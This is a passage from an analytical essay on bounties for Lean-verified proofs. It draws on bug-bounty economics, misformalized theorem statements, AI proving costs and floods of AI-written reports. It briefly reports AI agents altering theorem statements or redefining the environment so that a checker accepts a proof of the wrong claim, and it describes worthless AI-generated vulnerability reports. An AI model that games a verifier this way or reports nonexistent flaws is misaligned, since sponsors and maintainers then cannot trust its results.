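They then estimated what a researcher gains by staying with one program. The chance of finding a k-th bug there fell as k^−1.85, while accumulated rewards grew as k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as k^−0.45, so by the tenth bug it is about a third of its starting value. Across all programs, the payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19. Researchers can therefore expect to earn more by moving to another program once they have found the bugs that suit their skills, and many did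 move. In the simplest regression, each existing program received about 1.2 fewer reports for every new program that opened that month.

A single theorem pays only once, so these figures apply to sponsors who post a list. Solvers will probably choose the theorems that suit them, and they can stop working on a list while prizes remain. This may have happened on Proofgold, where solvers had claimed about 22 per cent of the bounties by 2025. Maillart and colleagues advise program managers to spend more on recruiting new people than on keeping those who have done well, because each newcomer has different skills and ways of thinking. They also suggest directing attention to major changes in the software. A sponsor of proofs could follow this advice by adding theorems in batches and announcing each batch.

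Sponsors also compete for participants. Evidence from HackerOne and Google suggests that a new prize draws many of its best participants from other prizes, so a second fund for the same kind of theorem may add fewer proofs than one would expect from its budget.

### Who takes part, and what they earn

Akgul and colleagues' *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) draws on 56 bug hunters who listed what mattered to them, 159 who rated those factors and 24 who gave interviews. Wang and colleagues cite it as finding that rewards are among the most important motives. Of the 159 raters, 124 were under 30 and 64 lived in South Asia. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022), which covers 124,172 reports on HackerOne from 2014 to 2021, found that the hunters' locations resemble those of online gig workers more than those of software developers.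 A fixed sum in dollars is worth more where wages are low, which may partly explain this.

Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, studied 82 programs and 2,504 contributors. Contributors who kept to a particular project gave different reasons for taking part from those who worked across many. A proof bounty might likewise attract both specialists who already care about the theorem and people with a good prover who will try anything that pays.

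A few people do most of the successful work. Ruohonen and Allodi's *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) reports very uneven output on the platform Open Bug Bounty, where about 19 per cent of hackers had disclosed just one flaw. In Maillart and colleagues' HackerOne data, the share of researchers with more than x rewarded finds in a program falls as 1/x^1.63 among the more productive ones, so passing a threshold ten times higher is about 43 times rarer. In Google's recent figures, too, most newcomers find nothing and a small group accounts for the growth. Income is probably even more concentrated than bug counts, since the largest rewards go to the hardest finds.

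### Erdős's prizes and the value of prestige

The mathematician Paul Erdős offered prizes for problems he couldn't solve, from a few dollars to several thousand, depending on how hard he thought they were. Endre Szemerédi won $1,000 for proving, in a paper published in 1975, that any set of whole numbers with positive density contains evenly spaced runs of every length. Erdős joked that the prizes broke the minimum-wage law. Many winners framed their cheques instead of cashing them. After Erdős died in 1996, the mathematician Ronald Graham continued to pay the prizes.

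Erdős's prizes were far too small to pay for the work, so the winners must have wanted something else. Other mathematicians could tell from an Erdős prize that a very good judge of problems had failed to solve the problem and considered it worth solving. This depended on Erdős's reputation, so an unknown sponsor who offers $100 for a lemma can't expect the same effect. It is also hard to say how much the prizes added, because mathematicians would have worked on many of these problems without them.

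Other communities also value standing. Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests carried cash prizes, and the company's managers told Boudreau and colleagues that performance hardly differed between contests with and without them. Results counted toward a public rating that employers such as Google and Facebook used in hiring. Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*, an account of the work by Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, gives standing among peers as one reason hackers report flaws to companies that pay nothing. On the Lean forum, Andrew Yang told Khoriaty that most people were not there for the money, and that people already helped strangers with lemmas as part of ordinary collaboration.

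A sponsor with little money can therefore offer credit, such as a permanent public record of who proved what. An AI agent does not benefit from a place in a ranking, but the company behind it may want the publicity. That may be why OpenAI did not hurry to collect $1 million from Justin Sun.

### Who carries the risk

Kyle Miller objects that bounties leave the uncertainty with the people doing the work, and the model's numbers make this objection look serious. Each of the 16 solvers has about a 5 per cent chance of collecting $10,000 and a 95 per cent chance of losing $500, for an average gain of $9. Few people would accept those terms for a month of their own time, so a race between individuals would probably attract fewer than 16. The risk would matter much less to a company that tries hundreds of theorems, because its wins and losses would average out.

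Bolton Bailey's proposal to auction the exclusive right to a bounty for a limited period would remove much of the waste. If the 16 solvers take turns and stop at the first proof, the chance of success is still 81 per cent, but on average only about eight of them need to try, and total spending falls from $8,000 to about $4,100. Taking turns is slower, since up to 16 periods may pass before anyone finds a proof. Speed was Mac Malone's first argument for a race, but a sponsor with no deadline has little reason to insist on a race.

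Research on InnoCentive, a platform for scientific contests, supports Malone's point about reaching unknown solvers. Boudreau and colleagues cite its finding that solvers were more likely to solve a problem the further it was from their field. A sponsor who picked a contractor by credentials would tend to miss such people. Malone also pointed out that buyers of large design contracts often pay several candidates a small fee for samples before choosing one, which spreads the risk while still letting buyers search among several candidates.

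Bug bounties have tried similar compromises. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, discusses a proposal to invite only proven researchers, raise prices with each successive find and pay grants to talented people even if they find nothing. The consultancy objects that this hardly differs from hiring a firm for an audit, and that newcomers can't build the reputation they need for an invitation. Trail of Bits sells such audits, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the second objection applies directly to proofs, since invitations would shut out the unknown solvers a checker lets a sponsor accept. Paying grants to untrusted solvers is also difficult, because a kernel can't check whether someone who failed to find a proof really tried.

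### What an AI proof costs

An AI system's operator needs to know roughly what an attempt will cost before entering a race. Logical Intelligence published unusually detailed figures in January 2026, when its Aleph prover had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench at an average cost of $67.93 per problem. Aleph solved 500 in a first run limited to $100 per problem, 137 more in a second run limited to $300, and 31 of the remaining 35 in a third limited to $1,000.

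The cost per solution rose steeply, from about $54 each for the first 637 to about $349 each for the next 31, with one at $1,012. The August average of about $74 for all 672 implies that the last four cost roughly $1,100 each, if the company counted costs in the same way. A solver who budgets for the average will give up on the problems that most need a bounty. The figures cover computing for a finished system, which was not on public sale in January, but not the cost of building it. There are no comparable figures for research problems, though Paradigm's $150,000 for an unfinished verified compiler gives some idea of what a larger project can cost.

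Cheaper attempts don't necessarily reduce waste. In the model, only the ratio of prize to cost matters. If an attempt costs $68 instead of $500 and still succeeds one time in ten, a prize of $1,360 attracts the same 16 solvers and gives the same 81 per cent chance of a proof. But if the sponsor leaves the prize at $10,000, 147 solvers enter and together spend almost that much. If some of them also submit their failed attempts, the sponsor receives many invalid proofs. And if they all use the same prover, most of the money they spend goes on repeated failures or copies of the same proof.

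So a sponsor gains from falling costs mainly by lowering the prize, which requires knowing what a proof costs. Maillart and colleagues describe a scheme from bug bounty research that could help. The reward starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports the bug. Only the first report earns it, so researchers who wait for a higher reward risk losing it to a rival. Logical Intelligence did something similar with its own spending limits. A sponsor could start the prize for a theorem at $100 and let it rise. But the scheme depends on competition. A company that knows it has the only system able to prove the theorem can wait for the prize to rise.

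Some of the expense comes from faulty statements. Over the three runs, Aleph, which could also read the original problems in English, found and corrected errors in 27 of the formal versions. It found twelve of these in the third run, after attempts under the lower limits, and the published costs exclude what the company had already spent on those twelve problems. Under a bounty, the solver would bear that loss.

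## Writing a formal statement that says what the sponsor means

Of the 27 faulty statements that Aleph found in PutnamBench, 12 were among the 35 problems that its two cheaper runs left unsolved. Logical Intelligence checked every correction by hand, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all 12 corrections to the unsolved problems. A theorem that a good prover fails to prove is therefore much more likely than others to be misstated, and the same may be true of an unclaimed bounty.

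Aleph could compare each statement with the English original. A solver who has only the Lean file, or who only wants the money, will prove the statement in the file even if it isn't the theorem the sponsor wanted.

### A worthless proof that wins the money

A perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, meaning the divisors smaller than the number itself. For example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether an odd perfect number exists. Suppose a sponsor offers $10,000 for a proof that none does, and writes the challenge file with Mathlib, the large mathematics library that Lean's users maintain:

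```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

theorem bounty : ∀ n : ℕ, 1 < n → Odd n → ¬ IsPerfect n := sorry
```

The first line defines a perfect number as one that equals the sum of its divisors. The theorem is that no odd number above 1 is perfect. The file compiles and looks like the conjecture, but in Mathlib `n.divisors` includes n itself. The sponsor needed `n.properDivisors`. Every n above 1 has at least the divisors 1 and n, so the sum is at least n + 1 and can't equal n, which proves the posted theorem. The same argument works for even numbers, so it doesn't help settle whether odd perfect numbers exist.

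A solver who submits this proof has changed no definition and added no axiom, so Comparator will accept it, and the sponsor will owe $10,000 for a fact nobody needed to pay for. The solver may not know that anything is wrong, since an automated prover can stop as soon as it finds a short proof.

### How statements go wrong

Some faults come from Lean's conventions. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib supplies one where a mathematician would call the expression undefined. For example, 2 divided by 0 is 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five collections of Lean problems for such faults and found many statements that divide or subtract without ruling out these cases.

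They also describe a statement with contradictory hypotheses from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The author wanted N to be the smallest period of a sequence, so he or she required that no number below N be a period. But 0 counts as a period of every sequence, because shifting a sequence by 0 leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the condition, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

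A bad definition can have the same effect. Contributors to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of research problems in Lean, once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But all except finitely many of a polynomial's coefficients are 0, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials was automatically true. In another file, a condition on how fast a group grows had to hold for every n, including n = 0, where the permitted size was 0 for any positive exponent.

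Misplaced quantifiers also cause errors. Erdős Problem 944 is about whether graphs with certain colouring properties exist. The first formal version fixed the set of vertices before introducing the graph, so it required such a graph to exist on every set of vertices, however small.

Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, sorted the 291 faults that contributors had fixed by May 2026, when the collection had 2,615 statements:

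| Kind of fault | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source | 140 | The vertex set fixed too early in Problem 944 |
| Misunderstanding a Lean type or operator | 103 | The definition of odd coefficients |
| Unstated convention in the source | 23 | An inequality meant for large N, posted for every N above 0 |
| Source altered in retelling | 15 | A later paper left out an "at most" |
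| Lean syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| Mistake in the source itself | 1 | The original wording of Erdős Problem 728 |

In 39 of the 291 cases (13 per cent), the problem was at least partly in the source, so comparing the Lean file with the source word by word would not have been enough. Published theorems have such gaps too. One article in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gives an upper bound that contains the factor log ℓ and doesn't exclude ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails. A solver looking for a disproof would start with that case, which an expert would skip without thinking.

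### How many statements are faulty

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) give sponsors the best measurement of how often formal statements contain mistakes, in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months they wrote by hand Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 recent papers, and mathematicians experienced in Lean reviewed each one in depth. The team then asked two AI models to look for mistakes, running one of them twice. These audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements that had passed human review. In another seven cases, they found that the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

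So even careful experts got about one statement in five wrong at the first attempt. A sponsor will probably do worse if they have less experience or if their theorem needs new definitions. Browning and colleagues chose mainly theorems that were easy to state, and Mathlib already had every definition needed for 36 of the 50.

Other figures vary widely. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found errors in about 40 per cent of the formal statements in miniF2F, a much-used set of competition problems. Aleph's 27 corrections are only 4 per cent of PutnamBench, but they are just the faults that one prover came across while working on something else. The 291 fixes in Formal Conjectures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many faults remain or how many statements needed more than one repair. Browning and colleagues report that by 2 October 2026 the collection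 had grown to 3,604 statements, with 511 fixes. That was 220 more fixes than a few months earlier, even though human reviewers look at every contribution.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan Lean statements for known hazards and ran them on 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs gave 4,833 warnings and in 398 cases also proved the fault, for example by finding numbers for which the theorem fails. Several of the versions are copies of one another, so these totals aren't rates either. But they suggest that a machine can prove only a small part of the suspected faults, and that a person has to judge the rest.

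### Faults that solvers found

Provers find faults because a faulty statement is often easy to prove or disprove. DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the whole Formal Conjectures collection, and Firsching and colleagues write that inspecting the results mostly turns up misformalizations. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft version of Erdős Problem 918, which led the contributors back to two papers from the 1960s that state the condition differently. Problem 128 turned out to be trivial as worded on the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, because the site had "subgraph" where Erdős had written the narrower term "induced subgraph".

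The best-known case is Problem 124, which Boris Alexeev settled with Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until it had found a trivial proof. Firsching and colleagues, who maintain the Lean file, write instead that the formal statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof didn't use. Both accounts may be right, since removing a superfluous hypothesis does not make the question as hard as the one Erdős had in mind. If the problem had carried a bounty, the sponsor and the solver could each have cited one of these accounts in their favour.

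Sometimes an AI system changes the statement, as Claude Code did for the Manifund applicant and Paradigm's agents did with their specification. Firsching and colleagues guard against provers that get the kernel to accept a proof of something other than the intended statement by redefining local parts of the environment. Firsching and colleagues, the Manifund applicant and Paradigm do not report how often this happens. Aleph also changed statements, but openly and subject to review. A bounty can allow that too, as long as the solver's version replaces the sponsor's only with the sponsor's agreement.

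### A challenge file that people can read

The simplest protection is a separate challenge file that the solver can't edit. GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, recommends this in *Updates* (2026) to anyone whose proofs come from an AI system. The bare theorem statements stay in their own directory, and the developer checks each proof against them.

Palomar, a public registry of Lean-checked results, has rules that a sponsor could copy. The challenge file may have at most 1,000 lines and 100 kilobytes. Every definition in it needs a precise meaning and a written explanation. The file may import only Lean, Mathlib and two other libraries, and the registry flags any use of those two because they add to what a reader has to trust. The proof may use anything. A sponsor should also name the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, since a later version of Mathlib can change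 what a definition means.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend that authors who draft with AI turn off Lean's `autoImplicit` feature, so that Lean reports an error when a variable is mistyped. With the feature on, Lean may treat the misspelling as a new variable and compile the file anyway.

These rules prevent a solver from altering the theorem and make it easier for others to notice a mistake, but they don't guarantee that anyone will. In the forum discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Timothy Chow distinguished famous conjectures from ordinary lemmas in a preprint, and said that an average referee would find the Lean versions of such lemmas very hard to check. A sponsor's own lemma may have had only one reader, while many people have read Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

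### Testing the statement before posting it

A sponsor can test a definition on inputs with known answers, as programmers usually do with functions. In the example above, the test would be a one-line lemma that 6 is perfect. Lean would reject it because the divisors of 6 add up to 12 under the faulty definition. Formal Conjectures asks contributors to include such lemmas with every new definition, and in an early 2026 release, tests and basic facts about definitions made up 23.8 per cent of all statements.

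The most useful test for a theorem with hypotheses is to exhibit one object that satisfies them all. This would have exposed both the sequence without a smallest period and the polynomials that don't exist. But such tests examine the definitions one at a time, so they miss a theorem that combines correct definitions incorrectly, as in Problem 944. They also miss any case the author didn't think to test.

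A sponsor can test a formal statement against special cases that are already known. Firsching and colleagues give the example of Hadamard matrices, square grids of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. The conjecture is that one exists for every size 4k, and mathematicians have constructed them for every k up to 166. Before posting the full conjecture, a sponsor could prove some of the small cases in Lean from the same definitions. If one can be disproved instead, the formal statement is wrong. This test does little to catch a fault that only matters beyond the known range, or one that makes the theorem easier without contradicting known results.

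The sponsor can also check the statement by deleting a hypothesis that ought to be essential. The conjecture that there are no odd perfect numbers becomes false without the word "odd", since 6 is perfect. The sponsor's faulty version stays true without it, which is a clear sign of a mistake.

AI models can do much of this work cheaply. Browning and colleagues told their auditors to look for subtle errors, test special cases and, if possible, find an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof of the theorem. The team fixed the errors the audits found, then published the statements. Solvers proved 40 of the 50 in about six weeks, and nobody has reported another misformalization. This is good evidence for the method, although it comes from a single project.

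Older models were less reliable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems whose faults they already knew. It caught 91 per cent of the faults, but three out of four of its warnings were false alarms. A sponsor with only one theorem can still check every warning.

### Letting solvers attack the statement

Some faults will survive all this, and the sponsor can pay outsiders to find them. One way is to accept a proof of the statement's negation as well, as Proofgold does. Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, does the same in a benchmark of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The best model proved or disproved 147 of them.

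The rule catches statements that are accidentally false. If the sponsor in the example had left out the condition 1 < n, a solver could have disproved the theorem with n = 1, whose only divisor is 1. But the theorem as posted is trivially true, so nobody can prove its negation and the rule doesn't help. The rule also misses contradictory hypotheses, because they make a theorem trivially true.

A trial period can catch more kinds of fault. For the first month, say, the sponsor pays $500 to whoever first shows that the statement is faulty, and offers the $10,000 for a proof only afterwards. Lean can check the evidence if it is a trivial proof, a counterexample, a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other, or a known special case that fails. A human would have to judge a report that the definition isn't the one experts use.

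Someone who discovers the trivial proof during a trial period may keep quiet and wait for the $10,000. Waiting pays more on average if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that nobody else reports the fault and that the solver is then first to claim the prize. Few people may look at an obscure theorem in its first month, so the chance could be higher than that. A sponsor can remove the incentive to wait by paying no more for a trivial proof after the trial than during it.

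When a sponsor asks for an unknown answer, such as the smallest number with some property, the solver has to supply the number as well as the proof. The solver could write "the smallest number with this property", which is correct but useless. Firsching and colleagues mark the place where the answer goes but leave it to people to judge whether an answer is meaningful. The marker also stops solvers from changing the question through their answer. Without it, a solver could complete 1 / 2 × 2 = ? with 0 by choosing natural numbers, where 1 / 2 rounds down to 0, or with 1 by choosing fractions. A sponsor can avoid most of these problems by asking for a numeral or for a yes or no.

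### Second versions and public registries

Two people who formalize the same theorem independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. If they then prove in Lean that their versions agree, any remaining mistake must be in both. They should compare the definitions before the theorems. In the perfect number example, a second author would probably use proper divisors, and an attempt to prove the two definitions equivalent would fail at 6. Comparing only the final theorems would be much harder, because the faulty one is true, so proving the two equivalent would require proving the original conjecture. Once someone has proved both theorems, their equivalence follows automatically, so it is not evidence that they mean the same thing.

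The method roughly doubles the cost of writing the statement. It also fails if both authors rely on the same defective source or start from a draft by the same AI model. A second version isn't worth paying for on a $100 lemma, but its cost would be very small compared with a $1 million prize.

Registries let many people share the work of reading statements. Kim Morrison launched one, Palomar, in August 2026, according to the timeline of Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Terence Tao, who sits on Palomar's scientific advisory board, explains in *Palomar*, on the blog What's new, that readers without much experience of Lean find it hard to tell whether a collection of files proves what its owner claims. The registry runs Comparator on a fixed version of the files and, according to Palomar's *Lean-verified mathematics*, publishes the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the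 reviewers' comments. Its maintainers warn submitters that passing the automatic check does not establish that a statement is faithful to its source, or that the result is new or important.

*VibeRegistry / slopnet* describes a smaller registry that GasStationManager started in February 2026 with two entries. Human experts can use it to sign off that a Lean statement matches the one in the literature.

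Palomar registers finished proofs, so a sponsor can't use it to get an open statement reviewed. The sponsor can still reuse definitions from the registry, which are safer than new ones if other people have used and commented on them. Registering a winning proof also gets it a few more readers, though the sponsor may already have paid by then.

### What to pay for a proof of the wrong theorem

If a solver proves a faulty statement, the sponsor can pay in full, pay less or pay nothing. The rules should specify which in advance, because afterwards the sponsor and the solver will each find good reasons for the outcome that favors them.

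The case for full payment is that the solver did what the sponsor asked. The sponsor wrote the statement and was in the best position to check it. Solvers who can count on the checker's verdict also don't have to worry that the sponsor will change their mind. Yoichi Hirai paid on these grounds when someone claimed the `False` bounty on Proof Market with a redefinition. But full payment rewards people for searching a list of bounties for mistakes instead of proving theorems, and with good automated provers they can search the whole list in a day. If one statement in five is faulty, a sponsor of a hundred $10,000 bounties could lose $200,000.

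Voiding the bounty protects the sponsor's money but puts the whole risk on solvers. Someone may have spent weeks, or hundreds of dollars on computing, before the fault was found. A sponsor could also receive a sound proof and then falsely claim the statement was faulty to avoid paying. Solvers who expect this will stay away, and those who find a fault will have no reason to report it.

For large rewards, the best rule seems to be to pay a reduced sum, announced with the bounty. The solver gets the same $500 that a report during the trial period would have earned, and the sponsor posts a corrected statement with the remaining $9,500. The solver should then have a few weeks to adapt the proof before anyone else can compete. If the correction is only cosmetic, the proof will be easy to adapt and the solver will collect the rest, so a sponsor gains little by inventing a fault. The sponsor could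 still cheat by making the corrected theorem much harder, so somebody else has to approve the correction.

A flat $500 is too little when the faulty theorem was weaker than intended but still hard to prove, because the solver has done real work and the sponsor may have received something of value. In such cases, the rules could let the person who approves the correction award up to half the reward. These procedures are not worth the trouble for small bounties. A sponsor who has promised $50 should pay it, fix the file and post it again.

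## Handling large numbers of worthless submissions

In June 1908 the Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The mathematician Paul Wolfskehl had left the money in his will. MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site, values the prize at about a million pounds today. Within a year more than 620 people had claimed to have proved the theorem, according to Times Higher Education's *Wiles plus Fermat equals a tidy sum*. All of them were wrong, and the prize stayed open until Andrew Wiles collected it in 1997.

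Entrants for the Wolfskehl Prize only had to mail in a proof, but someone in Göttingen had to find the mistake in it. If that took half a day per entry, the first year's entries would have kept one mathematician busy for more than a year. From 1909 the job fell to Edmund Landau, the head of the mathematics department. According to *Wolfskehl Prize*, he received dozens of confused proofs every month, while few serious mathematicians took any interest in the prize. Landau had cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and gave the manuscripts to students, who filled in the cards. In the 1970s an assistant at Göttingen was still answering three or four letters a month. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, gives the total as roughly three metres of correspondence.

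### Invalid reports before and after AI

Companies that run bug bounties had the same trouble long before language models. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites figures from two platforms. Bugcrowd marked 34.5 per cent of the submissions to its public programs as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015, and HackerOne marked 54 per cent as invalid before it took measures in 2015. Some were spam or out of scope. Others described flaws that didn't exist, often because the sender had forwarded the output of an automated scanner without checking it.

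AI made worthless security reports easier to write and harder to dismiss. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has about thirty billion installations. The project started paying for security reports through HackerOne in April 2019, and by January 2026 it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000. In earlier years more than 15 per cent of the reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive for "submitting made up lies".

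It is hard to tell how much the bounty contributed to the flood of bad reports. HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise for Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid for reports. Reports to curl did drop after the bounty ended, but the project had moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg (2026) admits in *curl security moves again* that some senders may not have found the new address. In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and received even more reports than before. These were of better quality. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, the confirmed share recovered to about 15 or 16 per cent. So ending the bounty did not keep the volume down for long. It may have driven away people who invented flaws, but the AI tools had also improved.

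On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities, one part of its paid bug-reporting program for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had already complained in March about invented and trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

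Three weeks after Google's pause, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that worthless AI reports to curl had practically disappeared since the spring. Google and curl may be describing similar reports differently. Stenberg does not count an accurate bug report as slop, but a program that pays only for vulnerabilities would probably reject it. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says that about 43 per cent of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 were about ordinary bugs with no security consequences. It also reviews 45 findings from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's tool for scanning open-source code. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

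Companies and platforms have begun to use AI to sort AI-written submissions. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* describes a surge in February 2026 that led the company to extend its AI triage system to all standard triage. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, its own triage agent costs $2 per report and agrees with human decisions 85 per cent of the time. At that rate, the agent and a human would disagree on about 200 of the 1,390 reports, and some of those could involve real flaws.

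### Valid reports that arrive too fast

Better reports have increased curl's workload. By the middle of 2026 the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (2026) mentions about ten a day during one stretch in October. According to Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report takes hours or days to assess, and a good one takes longer than a bad one. Once the team has confirmed a problem, fixing it is usually quick. Many reports describe combinations of options that no real user would choose, but the team still has to work out whether anything could go wrong.

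Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. Over 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) expects each report to take no less work, but more people to share it. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

Others have similar backlogs. HackerOne (2026) reports that security teams fix critical flaws 61 per cent faster than two years earlier, but the number of valid, unresolved findings has grown by 131 per cent. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who has welcomed corrections to his books for more than fifty years, has put off looking at those sent after 25 November 2026 until he can publish updated lists of known errors. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) explains that he insists on verifying each correction himself, and that most recent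 ones repeat errors others had already reported.

A filter for false reports wouldn't help Knuth or curl much. A sponsor of proofs is better protected, because a theorem needs only one proof and the sponsor can close the bounty when it arrives. The sponsor then has to handle roughly as many valid proofs as there are theorems on the list. But if a new AI system can prove most of the list in a week, the sponsor must have the money ready.

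### Why solvers don't check their own work

Laszka and colleagues built a model to explain why bug hunters send so many invalid reports. A hunter spends time t looking for flaws and finds D(t) candidates, of which a fraction Φ are real. The hunter can spend more time, v, checking candidates and discarding the false ones, and sends everything else to the company. The company pays a bounty b for each real flaw. If the hunter's time is worth W per hour, the profit is

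b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

In this formula, checking only lowers the hunter's payoff, because it adds no real flaws and a false report carries no penalty. The hunter's best choice is therefore v = 0, while the company spends C to process each report, real or false.

The company can accept reports only from hunters whose past accuracy is above a threshold, or limit how many reports each hunter may send. Laszka and colleagues propose a third policy, the validation reward, in which the company raises the bounty but deducts a charge for every invalid report.

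In the paper's main example, a real flaw is worth 10 to the company, processing a report costs 1, and one candidate in five is real. Without any policy, the company does best with a bounty of 2.07 and gets four false reports for every real one. An accuracy threshold of 74 per cent raises the company's net benefit by 70 per cent, and the charge raises it by 69 per cent. The limit on reports can raise it by 55 per cent, but a badly chosen limit leaves the company worse off than no policy. Solving the paper's equations for the 74 per cent threshold shows that the company gets about 93 per cent fewer false reports but also loses about a quarter of the real ones, because hunters who have to check their work spend less time searching.

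The results change when the model includes a second group of hunters who check more slowly. The charge now improves the company's position by up to 52 per cent, the threshold by 31 and the limit by 13. A threshold requires everyone to reach the same accuracy, whereas the charge lets slow checkers, who probably include beginners, decide how much checking is worth their time. If the bounty is too low, the policies do not help and may drive hunters away.

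These are calculations from numbers that Laszka and colleagues chose, not measurements. HackerOne introduced both accuracy requirements and rate limits, and said that the share of invalid reports fell from 54 to around 25 per cent.

### Fees and deposits

A refundable deposit works much like the charge in the model. The solver pays it along with the submission and gets it back if the submission is valid. Suppose the prize is V, the deposit is d, and the solver thinks the submission has a probability p of being valid. The work is already done, so submitting pays on average only if

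p × V > (1 − p) × d

Submitters therefore break even on average when the deposit is V × p / (1 − p). The table gives this deposit for a $10,000 prize and for a $1,220 prize, curl's average award according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*.

| Chance that the submission is valid | Break-even deposit, $10,000 prize | Break-even deposit, $1,220 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $101 | $12 |
| 5% | $526 | $64 |
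| 15% | $1,765 | $215 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $1,220 |

For a $10,000 prize, any deposit between $101 and $10,000 deters an entrant with a 1 per cent chance of winning but leaves entry profitable on average for one with a 50 per cent chance. The sponsor should choose a deposit near the bottom of that range. A $200 deposit deters anyone whose chance is below about 2 per cent, while an entrant with a 50 per cent chance loses $100 and wins $5,000 on average.

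The calculation depends on what solvers believe. Many of the people who wrote to Göttingen were presumably sure they were right, and someone 90 per cent sure of a worthless proof will readily pay a $200 deposit. But if the deposit covers the cost of finding the mistake, the sponsor no longer loses money on these entries. At $200 each, the 620 entrants of the first year would have paid $124,000 towards Landau's students.

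Deposits do the most harm to honest solvers with little money. A student may not be able to tie up $200 for a month, or may live in a country from which it is difficult to send money. A newcomer also can't know whether the sponsor is fair. A sponsor who keeps forfeited deposits earns money from every rejection, so it would be better for the deposits to go to an independent reader.

A fee that solvers never get back has the same drawbacks and also costs the winners money. Stuart Schechter made an early proposal that testers pay for the processing of their reports. Laszka and colleagues object that this would keep many hackers from reporting anything. Stenberg also rejected a fee for curl, because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would stop some people with real findings, but he did not rule it out for later.

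### Records, invitations and demonstrations

Filtering by reputation costs solvers no money, but newcomers have no reputation. If a sponsor accepts only people with a good record, a first-time solver has to earn one elsewhere, on easier problems that may have nothing to do with the theorem. An accuracy rule also punishes a beginner's first mistake heavily, since one false report out of two halves the score, while one out of fifty hardly changes it. It also does little against a cheat who can open a new account after each ban. Stenberg would like to require a minimum account age, which would make new accounts less useful to cheats but delay honest newcomers.

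A milder measure is to limit how many submissions a person may have open. In October curl lowered its limit on open proposals for code changes to two per contributor. Such a limit doesn't hinder a newcomer with one good proof, and it mainly slows people who submit in bulk, unless they use several accounts.

Invitations keep out nearly all worthless submissions but, as Trail of Bits objected, nearly all newcomers as well.

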